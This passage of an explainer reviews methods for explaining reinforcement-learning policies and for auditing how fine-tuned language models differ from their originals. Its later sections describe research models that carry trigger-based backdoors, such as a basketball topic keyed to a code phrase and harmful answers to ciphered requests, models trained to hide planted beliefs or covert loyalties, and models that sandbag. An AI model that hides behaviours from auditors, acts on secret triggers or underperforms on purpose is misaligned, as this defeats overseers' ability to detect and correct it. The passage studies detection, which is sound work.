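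Because the surrogates share tests, they also make some of the same errors, and an error that both make in the same state does not create a false difference. To remove remaining false differences, an optional refinement step splits leaves further, but only where the two trees disagree. Haldar and colleagues report that the joint trees describe differences concisely with no loss of fidelity compared with simpler approaches. Nair and colleagues had already compared models through two sets of rules in *What Changed?* (2021), but Haldar and colleagues object that this method requires each rule in one set to match a rule in the other, which may be impossible. All three methods are for classifiers, so they do not cover the later effects of a different choice.

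### Better, worse or unknown

A policy's reward may not cover everything its users care about. A doctor might train a policy to treat low blood pressure but also want to know how the policy affects patients' breathing. Yao and colleagues therefore let users define their own outcomes. Each outcome is a function g(s,a) that assigns an amount to each step, and the method adds up these amounts over a run.

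With a simulator, it estimates the expected totals by running both policies many times. With recordings alone, nobody has tried the new policy, so the researchers learn a model of the environment from the data and run the new policy in that. They repeat the estimate on resampled data to get a confidence interval, and then compare the interval with the estimate for the current policy:

- The new policy is better if the whole interval lies above the current policy's estimate.
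- It is worse if the whole interval lies below.
- Otherwise the difference is unknown.

If 90% of the old car's trips involve no hard braking, an interval of 93% to 97% for the new car gives the verdict "better," and one of 88% to 95% gives "unknown." A reader can't tell from "unknown" whether the data are too few or the policies are equally good. More data would give a definite verdict in the first case but might never do so in the second.

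In the last step, the method runs the new policy from many starting states. For each one, it lists the diverging regions in the order the policy passes through them and records the verdict for each outcome. It then fits a second set of rules that predict the regions and verdicts together from the starting state. The result is a sentence of the form "starting here, doing A instead of B in region R, and then C instead of D in region T, leads to more of this outcome and less of that one."

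This second set of rules can have to predict many combinations. If three regions always come up in the same order, a run can pass through any of eight subsets of them. Two outcomes with three possible verdicts each give nine combinations of verdicts, so there could be 72 combinations in total. The method will probably be readable only with few regions and few outcomes.

### Eleven states

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method on a problem with 11 states, s₀ to s₁₀, and two actions. The user wants to know how long a run takes and how often it visits two desired states, s₂ and s₆. The two policies choose different actions in s₀, s₁ and s₅. In s₀ both actions lead to the same next state, so only s₁ and s₅ are diverging states. In both, the new policy chooses action 1 instead of action 0, which adds one step to the run and takes the agent through a desired state.

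| Starting state | Changes met on the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ or s₁ | s₁, then s₅ | longer run, more visits to desired states |
| s₂ to s₅ | s₅ | longer run, more visits to desired states |
| s₆ to s₁₀ | none | the policies act the same |

The printed explanation uses seven sentences for this, one for each starting state from s₀ to s₅ and one for the rest, though three would be enough. The last group also shows that "unknown" is ambiguous. The outcome test alone cannot determine which policy is better from s₆ onwards, because both do exactly the same thing.

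### A route across a square

The other example is a continuous task in which an agent crosses a square from the bottom left corner to the right-hand edge. It can move 0.1 north, south or east. The reward is 10 for reaching the edge, between 3 and 7 for some small areas on the way, and -0.001 for every other step. The user would like the agent to stay in a band where y is at least 0.2 but below 0.3. The current policy goes north into this band and then east along it, so its only positive reward is the 10 at the end.

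Yao and colleagues compare it with a policy that earns more and differs in three regions:

1. At the left end of the band (x from 0 to 0.1), it goes north instead of east.
2. In the row above, with x from 0.1 to 0.2, it goes east instead of south.
3. Further along the same row, it again goes east instead of south.

Their explanation lists these changes and says that together they lead to less time in the band but more reward.

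The appendix gives enough detail to work out what each change contributes. The figures below are for a run that starts at x = 0.06 and y = 0.05, using the appendix's definition of the current policy:

| Changes adopted | Moves | Total reward | Steps in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 9.989 | 9 |
| first | 13 | 14.988 | 9 |
| first and second | 13 | 21.989 | 5 |
| all three | 12 | 21.990 | 1 |

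The first change moves the agent one step north into an area worth 5. The current policy then brings it back down into the band, so the reward rises from about 10 to about 15 and the agent spends as many steps in the band as before. The second change keeps the agent in the upper row until it reaches an area worth 7. The third only prevents it from coming down again, which adds 0.001 to the reward and reduces the time in the band by four steps.

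The explanation doesn't show any of this because it assesses the path only as a whole. A user who reads that the new policy earns more but spends less time in the band might reject it, even though the first change alone would earn 5 more without reducing the time in the band. Assessing each change separately would have shown this, but it would require more runs because the effect of one change can depend on the others. Here, the agent never reaches the upper row without the first change, so the second change alone has no effect.

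The description of the third region also contains a mistake. The main text places the region at x from 0.4 to 0.5, but in the appendix the current policy goes south at x from 0.5 to 0.6. If the current policy turned south at 0.4 to 0.5 and the area worth 7 stayed where the appendix puts it, the agent would come down just before reaching that area. The third change would then be worth about 7 instead of 0.001, and the second would gain almost nothing by itself.

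### Improving a policy on a budget of changes

The other half of the method chooses the new policy, with the aim of keeping the explanation short. It looks for the policy with the highest return that departs from the current one at most κ times per run, on average. This makes the task a constrained Markov decision process, an ordinary decision problem with a limit on a second total. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s, and let C(s,a) be 1 if a differs from the current policy's most likely action and 0 if it doesn't. A solver then maximises

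Σ x(s,a) R(s,a), subject to Σ x(s,a) C(s,a) ≤ κ.

Further constraints keep the numbers consistent by requiring that the agent leave each state as often as it enters or starts there. Yes-or-no variables allow only one action per state. Without them, the solver could use up the rest of the budget by making a change at random in some fraction of visits, which is hard to explain and follow.

In the 11-state problem, the changes in s₁ and s₅ earn 1 and 3. Consider one run from each state. The change in s₁ comes up in two of the 11 runs and the change in s₅ in six, so if these were the only changes available, the best choices would be as follows:

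| Departures allowed over the 11 runs | Best choice | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | change s₁ only | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | change s₅ only | 18 |
| 8 or more | change both | 20 |

Yao and colleagues compare their constrained method with policy iteration, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating the value of a policy's actions and switching to better ones. Their version always switches to the action with the largest gain. Policy iteration is designed to find the best policy and passes through intermediate ones only by accident. The constrained method found every policy that is best for a given budget, while policy iteration found some of them in the 11-state problem and only the final one on the square. A user of policy iteration would therefore not have seen the policy with two changes on the square, which Yao and colleagues suggest some users would prefer because the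 agent stays longer in the band.

The budget is only a rough guide to the length of the explanation, because it counts steps, not rules. The retrained car's new braking rule is short, but the car may apply it 50 times on a busy trip, using 50 departures. Ten separate rules for situations that each come up once in 100 trips would use an average of only 0.1 departures per trip. A small budget would therefore allow those ten rules but not the braking rule, even though the braking rule is far easier to explain.

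For continuous tasks, the method also needs candidate policies, from experts or from ordinary training. It finds the regions where any candidate diverges from the current policy and treats each region as a single state. It uses recorded runs to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one region to another and how much reward the agent collects on the way. It then solves the constrained problem for these few regions.

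The solution is the best policy in this reduced problem, but it may not be the best in the original. With the rewards in the appendix, the policy the researchers call optimal earns about 22 on the square. An agent that first went east through the areas worth 4 and 3, and then climbed to the one worth 7, would earn about 24.

The researchers demonstrated both halves of the method only on these two toy problems and ran no user study. A few rules can describe every divergence exactly in such small problems, so the examples don't show how accurate the regions would be for a policy with dozens of inputs. Narayanan and colleagues did test contrastive descriptions on people, but those descriptions were decision trees that left out consequences.

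### Asking about an alternative

Users with only one policy may still want to know why the agent doesn't do something else. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) build a second policy from the user's question. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, and the user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up.

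The method gives the actions in the question a bonus and adds it to the agent's own action values:

Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a),

where Q_t holds the values the agent learned, Q_I the bonus, and Q_f the values for the alternative policy. The bonus should be just large enough to make the agent prefer the user's actions. (The printed formula for it subtracts the two actions' rewards in an order that would make a worse action even less attractive, which is presumably a slip.) The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the current state, by a factor of

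w = e^(−(d/σ)²).

If σ is 5 squares, the factor is 0.37 at a distance of 5 squares and 0.02 at 10. The alternative policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first, then gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. This is a fairer comparison than forcing the agent to go right forever.

A learned model of the environment then predicts the most likely path under each policy. Classifiers translate the states and results along each path into words such as "next to a trap" or "at the goal." The explanation lists whatever appears on the agent's own path but not on the alternative.

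This subtraction can leave out the main reason. Suppose the agent's route passes through the forest and reaches the goal, while the user's route passes through the forest and ends in a trap. The explanation would include the goal but not the trap. The researchers also offer a longer version that lists what is unique to either path, which would include the trap. Neither version would include the forest, even if one route crossed one forest square and the other crossed six, because the method records only whether something happens, not how often.

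Yao and colleagues criticise the method for listing every state that only one path visits, when the policies may choose differently in just a few of them. If one policy turns a car onto another road, for example, the method lists every later position on that road, even if the policies chose differently only at the turn. They add that the method describes immediate outcomes but not long-term ones.

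In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which helped them more. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to those of a single action, and more information to less. The researchers point out that the best next move was usually obvious on this grid, which may have made the explanations of single actions seem trivial. The survey measured only what people liked, so it doesn't show whether they understood the agent better.

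### Explaining a trade-off

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, compare policies by their total costs. Their example is a robot that delivers packages in a building while minimising a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. For each of these concerns, the method looks for an alternative policy that does noticeably better on that concern and as well as possible on the others. It uses the same kind of constrained problem as Yao and colleagues, but the limit applies to a concern such as travel time instead of the number of changes.

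The robot then presents each alternative with its gains and losses and states that the gain isn't worth the loss. For instance, it might reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If the two routes are otherwise equal, the user can infer that the robot counts one collision as at least as bad as 5/0.4 = 12.5 minutes of travel. A user who would accept a collision to save 10 minutes can see that the robot has different priorities.

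Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could use these explanations. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for each second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best one available at those prices. The 99 people with valid answers judged three plans each. All of them saw the plan and its costs, and about half also saw the explanations. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 7.1. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model gives these chances of being right:

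| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's priorities match the prices | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's priorities do not match | 44% | 75% |

The second row matters more because it covers the cases where the user should object. Without explanations, people did slightly worse than guessing in those cases. But the explanations also gave people up to three alternatives with their costs, so they could find a better plan by adding up prices. That is useful in practice, but it does not show that they understood how the robot would behave elsewhere.

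Yao and colleagues object that such an explanation gives the difference in outcomes but not the decisions that cause it. Participants in the study could see both routes on a map, which partly fills this gap. If a policy's behavior can't be drawn on a map, a user would learn that more safety adds 5 minutes but not where the robot slows down. The method also requires a planner that knows how every action affects each objective, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network trained by trial and error.

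### Different ability or different preferences

Two policies can diverge because one of them is worse at the task or because they want different things. The distinction matters to someone choosing between them, because a difference in ability has a right answer and a difference in preference does not. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* offers a way to tell them apart. Gajcin and colleagues collect disagreements as Amitai and Amir do for their clips, and count a disagreement as one of preference if it meets three conditions:

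1. The agents are confident. Each agent's action values in the disputed state, turned into probabilities, put a high share on its favourite action, and the average of the two shares is above 0.8.
2. The agents rate the disputed state about equally, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Each agent is about as satisfied with where its own path ends as the other agent is with its own, again to within 0.1.

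Amitai and Amir's measure would leave out the disagreement between the cautious car and the fast car from the previous section. The two cars meet the third condition because each rates its own result at 0.9. If the fast car rated its result at only 0.5, the method would treat the disagreement as one of ability.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. A safe policy slows down and merges behind the other car. They trained further policies with an increasing reward for progress and compared each with the safe policy, with a twin trained on the same reward, and with a policy that had too little training to learn the task. Each cell gives the number of disagreements, followed by how many the method classed as preferences:

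| Weight on progress | Against the safe policy | Against a twin | Against an undertrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 / 0 | 2,910 / 0 | 2,691 / 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 / 182 | 2,000 / 0 | 2,001 / 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 / 216 | 1,843 / 0 | 2,006 / 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 / 927 | 2,000 / 0 | 3,000 / 0 |

The counts match what the cars did. With a weight of 1, the car still merged behind the other one, while with higher weights it sped up and merged in front. But a large number of disagreements does not by itself show that two policies learned from different rewards. The twins learned from the same reward for the same number of steps and still disagreed thousands of times, in one case about twice as often as a policy disagreed with the safe one.

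The classification relies on the agents' own action values, which may be wrong. An incompetent but overconfident agent could rate its bad result at 0.9 and be mistaken for one with unusual preferences. The undertrained policies did not cause this error, but the experiment included no agent that had learned the wrong values over a long training run. The confidence condition also depends on the size of the rewards. With five actions, if the other four are tied, an agent's share for its favourite exceeds 0.8 once the favourite's value is about 2.8 higher than theirs. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would make the same agent look far more confident without changing its behaviour.

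To describe the preferences, Gajcin and colleagues compare the states in which the two agents' paths end and report every input whose average differs statistically significantly. In the explanation for the merging task, the safe policy prefers smaller values of x, y, h and v and a larger value of u. This means the safe car ends up further back and slower, with a different sideways position, heading and steering angle. With hundreds of disagreements, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so a reader also needs to know how large each one is.

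The explanation also doesn't show when the two cars start to behave differently. That information is in the disagreement states the method has already classed as preferences. Someone could fit rules to those states, as Yao and colleagues do, and learn, for example, how far ahead the other car has to be before the fast car gives up on overtaking it.

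## Describing how a fine-tuned language model differs

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of one. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's customer-service conversations, and so produces a second policy to compare with the first. Developers usually know what they wanted this training to change, but not what else it changed.

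### Prompts have no short list of features

Yao and colleagues' method finds the states where two policies diverge and fits rules to them. Both steps are difficult with text. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so even one model gives different answers to the same prompt, and almost every prompt would count as a diverging state. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter. One participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026) noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet could have many different plots, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido, and wondered whether that made the stories similar.

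The rules also need features to test. A car's state has a gap and a speed, but *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) describes text as having an intractable number of dimensions. A rule that tests for single words, such as "invest," would miss a user who asks where to put their savings. Researchers therefore state conditions in ordinary language, such as "when the user asks for financial advice," or look for them in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute.

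Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model that refers to NBA basketball if the user's message starts with "Your SEP code is 432" and otherwise answers normally. Someone fully describing how it differs from the original would have to report that its behaviour has changed, how it has changed (it talks about basketball), and when (after that code). A method may find one of these and miss the others, so a single score for "finding the change" can hide which ones it missed.

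### Hypotheses drawn from answers

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) introduced a way to compare two sets of texts. It searches for a statement, such as "is military-related," that is true more often of one set than of the other. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, apply the same idea to the answers of two models:

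1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have another language model list the differences between the two answers to each prompt.
3. Group similar differences, and summarise each group as a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more than model B."
4. Collect answers to 500 new prompts. For each prompt, have a language model judge whether X applies more to A's answer, more to B's, or to neither.

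Two numbers describe how well a hypothesis holds up:

frequency = (prompts where X applies more to one answer) / (prompts tested)

accuracy = (prompts where X applies more to A) / (prompts where X applies more to one answer).

One test used a model that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gives more unethical, dangerous or harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). Some earlier work used a single score, the share of prompts where the described behavior applies more to the predicted model minus the share where it applies more to the other model. This hypothesis would score 3.4 points, but so would one that applied to every prompt and picked the right model only 51.7% of the time.

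The low frequency suggests that the harmful advice depends on the prompt, but it isn't clear from the hypothesis which features of the prompt matter. Using the 2022 method again to compare the 17 prompts with the other 483 could help identify them. Seventeen examples may be too few for a reliable answer, but more prompts would be easy to collect.

Some hypotheses can be checked without a language model as judge. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used more tables. A text search confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's.

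The method can't find behaviour that never appears in the answers. In another test, researchers had trained a model to assume that its user is female. The hypotheses described only side effects of that training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The model never stated its assumption, and few of the prompts gave it a chance to reveal it. The basketball model would be even harder to describe, because ordinary prompts don't contain its code. Without the code, its answers would look like the original model's, so the method would not even show that its behaviour had changed.

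### Tokens that become more likely

A model gives every possible token a score before it picks one. Fine-tuning can raise a token's score without making the token likely enough to appear in an answer. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for these changes by running the original and tuned models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, it subtracts the original model's scores from the tuned model's and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. The summary lists the tokens it keeps most often. A model trained on documents about baking might give "cake" a higher score even in texts about something else.

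They tested this on a model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. The summary contained tokens related to at least a third of them. Some of these tokens refer to a behaviour and others to its condition:

| Token | Planted belief | What the token gives |
|---|---|---|
| chocolate | recipes score higher if they include chocolate | behaviour |
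| decimal | numbers score higher with at least one decimal place | behaviour |
| Kotlin | nullable types lower the score of code in the language Kotlin | condition |
| Hindi | English loanwords lower the score of answers in Hindi | condition |

A reader who sees only the tokens can't tell which kind each one is. Kocher and colleagues also matched the tokens to beliefs on a list they already had. They matched "Tech," for example, to the belief that answers about technology score higher if they urge users to keep up with its progress. An auditor without the list could hardly have guessed that belief from the token.

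The choice of texts can provide evidence about the condition. When the texts were in Spanish or several languages, the summary included colours, which matches a belief that answers in Spanish score higher if they name a colour. When the texts contained maths problems, the summary pointed to a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor could compare summaries from many languages and subjects to see where each token appears, but this works only for conditions that someone thinks to test.

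### Differences in activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare activations instead of scores. They run both models on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtract the original's activations from the tuned model's at a middle layer, and average the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions. To interpret the average difference, they insert it into a model's activations and see which tokens the model predicts. They also use it for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the tuned model's activations while the model answers a prompt. When they steered the model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

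The method was tested on 33 models with planted changes, such as false facts about baking, a love of cats, or a secret word to hide in a guessing game. A language model acting as investigator had to work out what each model had learned, and another graded its answer from 1 to 5. With the activation results and five test prompts, the investigator scored at least 2 on 91% of the models and at least 4 on 30%. Without those results, it reached those scores on only 39% and 1% of the models, even with 50 test prompts. But an answer could score 2 with little detail. For the models with false facts, it only had to identify the general topic.

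Averaging over unrelated texts preserves the changes fine-tuning made everywhere but dilutes those it made only in certain contexts. Averaging the retrained car's change in braking over all roads would show that it brakes more, but not that it does so at gaps of 20 to 40 metres and speeds above 15. None of the 33 models had a trigger phrase, so the test doesn't show what the method would find in the basketball model.

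The traces also seem to come partly from how researchers plant behaviours. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards baking. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the part of the tuned model's activations that lies along the average difference and replaced it with the same part from the original model. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers the investigator's average score was no longer above 2. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than this one at every mixture they tried, including two unrelated texts per training example.

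Crosscoders avoid the averaging. They learn one dictionary of features for the activations of both models. Each feature is a direction, and only a few features are active on any given text. A feature that exists only in the tuned model may represent something the model learned in fine-tuning. Readers can look at the texts that activate the feature and guess a condition for the changed behavior, if the trigger occurs in those texts. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, point out that such methods locate a change without stating it in words. Crosscoders also require a lot of computation.

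### Asking a model about its own training

Another approach is to ask the tuned model what it learned. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe their new behaviours without being trained to do so. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability unreliable. Still, it seems to involve more than repeating the training data. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions changed when researchers changed the models' behaviour.

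Goel and colleagues trained models to give such descriptions. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each with its own hidden topic and a trigger code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any version, so that the version would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100.

The table gives average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for versions of the model Qwen3-4B. The second column gives the scores when the model answers the same question without the adapter, and the third gives the scores when another model guesses the topic from answers to 20 general questions. The last two rows are for triggers that were not in the adapter's training data.

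| Trigger | Direct question | 20 questions | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| code at the start | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| invisible space at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| invisible space anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

None of these questions contained the trigger. The adapter therefore brought out how a model had changed when ordinary questions could not.

The method did not reveal when the hidden behaviour appears. Goel and colleagues trained further adapters to give the first three digits of the trigger code instead of the topic, and these failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. Random guesses would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, so the adapters may have learned nothing about the codes. The researchers suggest that triggers may be harder to find than topics, because a model can name its topic by producing some of the hidden behaviour, but to name its trigger it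 has to work backwards from the part of the network that detects it. Similarly, someone may be able to see that a program prints "yes" for the right password without being able to work out the password.

The test also doesn't show whether the adapter can recognise that a model has changed, because every version had a hidden topic and the question implied that there was one.

The adapters were also very specialised. A second adapter, trained on models that had learned about a news event, scored 4.22 at recovering the headline but 1.22 at naming hidden topics. The topic adapter scored 1.25 at recovering headlines.

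### Adapters for many kinds of behaviour

Shenoy and colleagues extended the approach to a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and to more varied planted behaviours. These included odd habits, harmful roles, and wrong answers to maths questions unless the user gives a password. They also added a second stage of training that rewards accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or covert loyalty to a country, and not to confess them. An investigating model with access to the adapter could make ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best existing tool that looks inside the model.

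In another test, the adapter's reports again revealed more about behaviours than about the conditions that trigger them. Nine models answered harmful requests written in a cipher but refused them in plain text. A summary of the reports, limited to five guesses, included the willingness to answer harmful requests 57.8% of the time, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that during fine-tuning the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages, and the models did not learn to produce those. The same explanation could apply to the basketball model, since its code also comes from the user.

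Their scoring also gives little credit for getting the condition right. In one example from the instructions for judging individual reports, a model withholds information when users might harm animals. A report that the model mentions animal welfare on every subject counts as correct, even though it gets the theme right but the action and the condition wrong. By this standard, the adapter gave at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, but that figure doesn't measure how often its reports correctly stated when the behaviour occurs.

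### Plausible but false reports

A language model can describe itself convincingly but falsely. Planted behaviours are a good way to test these descriptions because researchers already know the right answer. The 100 test topics in the basketball experiment were new to the adapter, so it could not have averaged 4.76 by giving answers that were merely plausible.

Researchers can also use planted behaviours to measure how often an adapter produces false reports. Shenoy and colleagues applied theirs to two models that deliberately underperform on some tests (sandbagging). Some form of sandbagging was reported in 33.0% of answers for these models, but also in 15.8% of answers for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in 20 sandbags, a single such report would therefore raise the probability that a model sandbags from 5% to only about 10%. Rates over many questions are more informative,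 but the rate for the two sandbagging models may be higher partly because they share some irrelevant feature with the adapter's training examples.

The details of these reports were often wrong. A typical one described a model that would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the user included a password. Neither model had such a rule, but many of the adapter's training examples contained similar ones. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours it reported also came from its training examples. The adapter therefore can't reliably show whether a model has changed, and a precise condition in its report may be invented.

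A reported condition is at least easy to check. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) studies whether a model can state its own trigger, and counts a trigger as working if the hidden behaviour is frequent when the trigger is present and rare when it is absent. An auditor can test each proposed trigger on a set of prompts and discard any trigger that doesn't change the model's behaviour. A method that usually guesses wrong would therefore still be useful, as long as one of its guesses is right.

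### Behaviours that nobody planted

Methods that succeed on planted behaviours may not work as well on accidental changes. Minder and colleagues found that broad training, such as turning a text predictor into a chatbot, leaves few or no readable traces in the average activations. Researchers can also describe a planted behaviour in advance, whereas an accidental change may consist of many small shifts that don't fit into one sentence. For example, a model may become slightly more willing to help with fraud and slightly less willing to discuss medicine.

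Yoshida and colleagues tested self-description on changes that may not have been intended. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that others had published, and gave these and the two original models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A language model scored how far each answer complied. They used the change in average score to judge whether each fine-tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither in each category. They then trained adapters to report these changes, including a new design that receives the original model's activations and the effect of fine-tuning as separate inputs.

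The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the choice was between safer, unchanged and riskier. The "common answer" column shows the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer in the training data. The classifier predicts the change directly from the tuned model's activations.

| Test | Original model | Common answer | Classifier | Standard adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
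| New models, known categories | Qwen | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| | Gemma | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Known models, new categories | Qwen | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| | Gemma | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| | Gemma | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The tests in the last two rows are closest to a real audit, where both the model and the type of change may be new. In these tests, the standard adapter did worse than always giving the most common answer, and the new adapter did clearly better only for Qwen. On a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, the new adapter scored 26.3 for Gemma, below the 31.3 expected from random guesses. Models without an adapter did even worse, with Qwen's versions right only 12.9% of the time in the first test.

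The adapters can also write a paragraph about what changed, which the classifier can't do. In every test, another language model rated these reports well above those from models without an adapter. But the question always gave the adapters part of the condition by naming the category. For example, they were asked how a model's answers about cyberattacks had changed, so they didn't have to discover that the change involved cyberattacks.

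Even here, the right answers depend on the prompts the researchers chose. If a published model became riskier only when users wrote in Welsh, and none of the 1,523 requests were in Welsh, Yoshida and colleagues would record the model as unchanged and give a lower score to an adapter that correctly reported the risk.

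## Whether the explanations are accurate and people can use them

A description of a policy can fail because it is wrong or because people can't use it. The usual measure of accuracy is fidelity, but high average fidelity can hide how often a surrogate goes wrong over a whole run and in which situations.

### What average fidelity hides

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the car's policy in 99% of states, and a trip lasts 100 steps. If its errors are independent, the chance that it agrees at every step is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it would disagree with the policy at least once on about 63% of trips.

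Errors are rarely independent, because one state usually resembles the next. Over 100 trips of 100 decisions each, a surrogate with 99% fidelity makes 100 errors. These could all happen on one trip, leaving the other 99 described perfectly, or one could happen on each trip, leaving none described perfectly. Fidelity is the same in both cases, so it would help if researchers also reported the share of runs without an error.

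The average also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose the road is icy in 3% of the states the car visits. A surrogate could pick the wrong action in every icy state and still have 97% fidelity, but anyone who used it to find out how the car handles ice would always get the wrong answer.

Testers can avoid this by measuring fidelity separately in each region they care about, as long as they have enough states from each one. A random sample of 1,000 states would include only about 30 icy ones, and a surrogate that is wrong in 5% of icy states would get all 30 right about 21% of the time. With 300 icy states, a surrogate that is wrong in only 1% of them would get all 300 right 5% of the time. The easiest way to collect that many is to start the simulator on ice.

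A simple version of this test measures recall for each action, which is the share of the policy's uses of that action that the surrogate reproduces. Terra and colleagues, who turn textual explanations into rules, increased the number of levels per feature from two to five on MountainCar. Accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 91.6%, but average recall rose from 62.7% to 91.6%. The lower recall would fit a case where the two-level rules caught 94% of the uses of two of the car's three actions and never produced the third. To match the 87.9% accuracy, the policy would have to take that third action in only about 6% of states, so missing it would barely lower accuracy.

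### Testing beyond the visited states

Testers can also compare the policy and the surrogate in states the surrogate reaches by itself and in conditions absent from the recordings.

When someone runs a surrogate, the states it reaches matter. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, policies that learned only from states the network reached did worse than policies trained with DAgger, which also uses states the imitator reaches. A fidelity score based only on the network's states could miss the mistakes behind this difference.

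Sampling can always miss an exception, but for a small network a solver can check a whole range of states. The user specifies the range and an action, and the solver either finds a state in that range where the network takes the action or proves that none exists. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a lander close to the ground would ever push itself downwards.

The same kind of query could test a surrogate's rule. To check "the car brakes when the gap is below 20," the solver would look for a state with a shorter gap in which the network does something else. If none exists, the rule holds for every such state, including those the car never visited. However, solving time rises steeply with network size, and the largest networks in these tests were only 16 by 16. Someone also has to choose the right queries, and Kohler and colleagues used random ones because nobody knows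 how to design a set that covers every risk.

Measuring a surrogate's return takes less work. The return depends on the states the surrogate reaches, and serious mistakes lower it. On CartPole, Terra and colleagues' two-level rules matched 73% of the policy's actions but earned only 17% of the highest reward in their tests on that task. A return this low shows that the rules are wrong in some important states. A high return is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a surrogate can do well by acting differently from the policy, as one of Ringer and Tokic's trees did. The return also doesn't show which states the surrogate gets wrong.

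### Scoring textual explanations

Terra and colleagues also measure two problems that accuracy and return don't distinguish. The first is missing coverage, the share of recorded states that meet none of the conditions in the explanation. The second is duplication, the number of conditions that the explanation gives for more than one action. If the car's explanation is "I brake when the gap is medium" and "I accelerate when the gap is medium," a passenger can't tell what the car will do then.

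Both depend on how many rare patterns the method discards before it writes the conditions. The table gives averages over the four tasks:

| Share of data kept | States not covered | Duplicated conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2% | 4.4 | 64.6% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 3.5 | 64.6% |
| 70% | 3.7% | 3.1 | 67.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 1.5 | 63.1% |

Keeping everything gives full coverage and the fewest duplicates but the lowest accuracy. This is probably because each condition includes only the feature values that all the states in a group share, so a few unusual states can make the condition vague.

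Terra and colleagues also tried adjusting the cut-offs between levels after writing the explanation. On MountainCar, adjusting the cut-offs to remove duplicates reduced the average number of duplicates from 1.9 to 0.9 and raised accuracy from 91.6% to 92.8%. Adjusting for the best F1 score raised accuracy further, to 93.7%, but increased the duplicates to 3.5, making this version the most contradictory.

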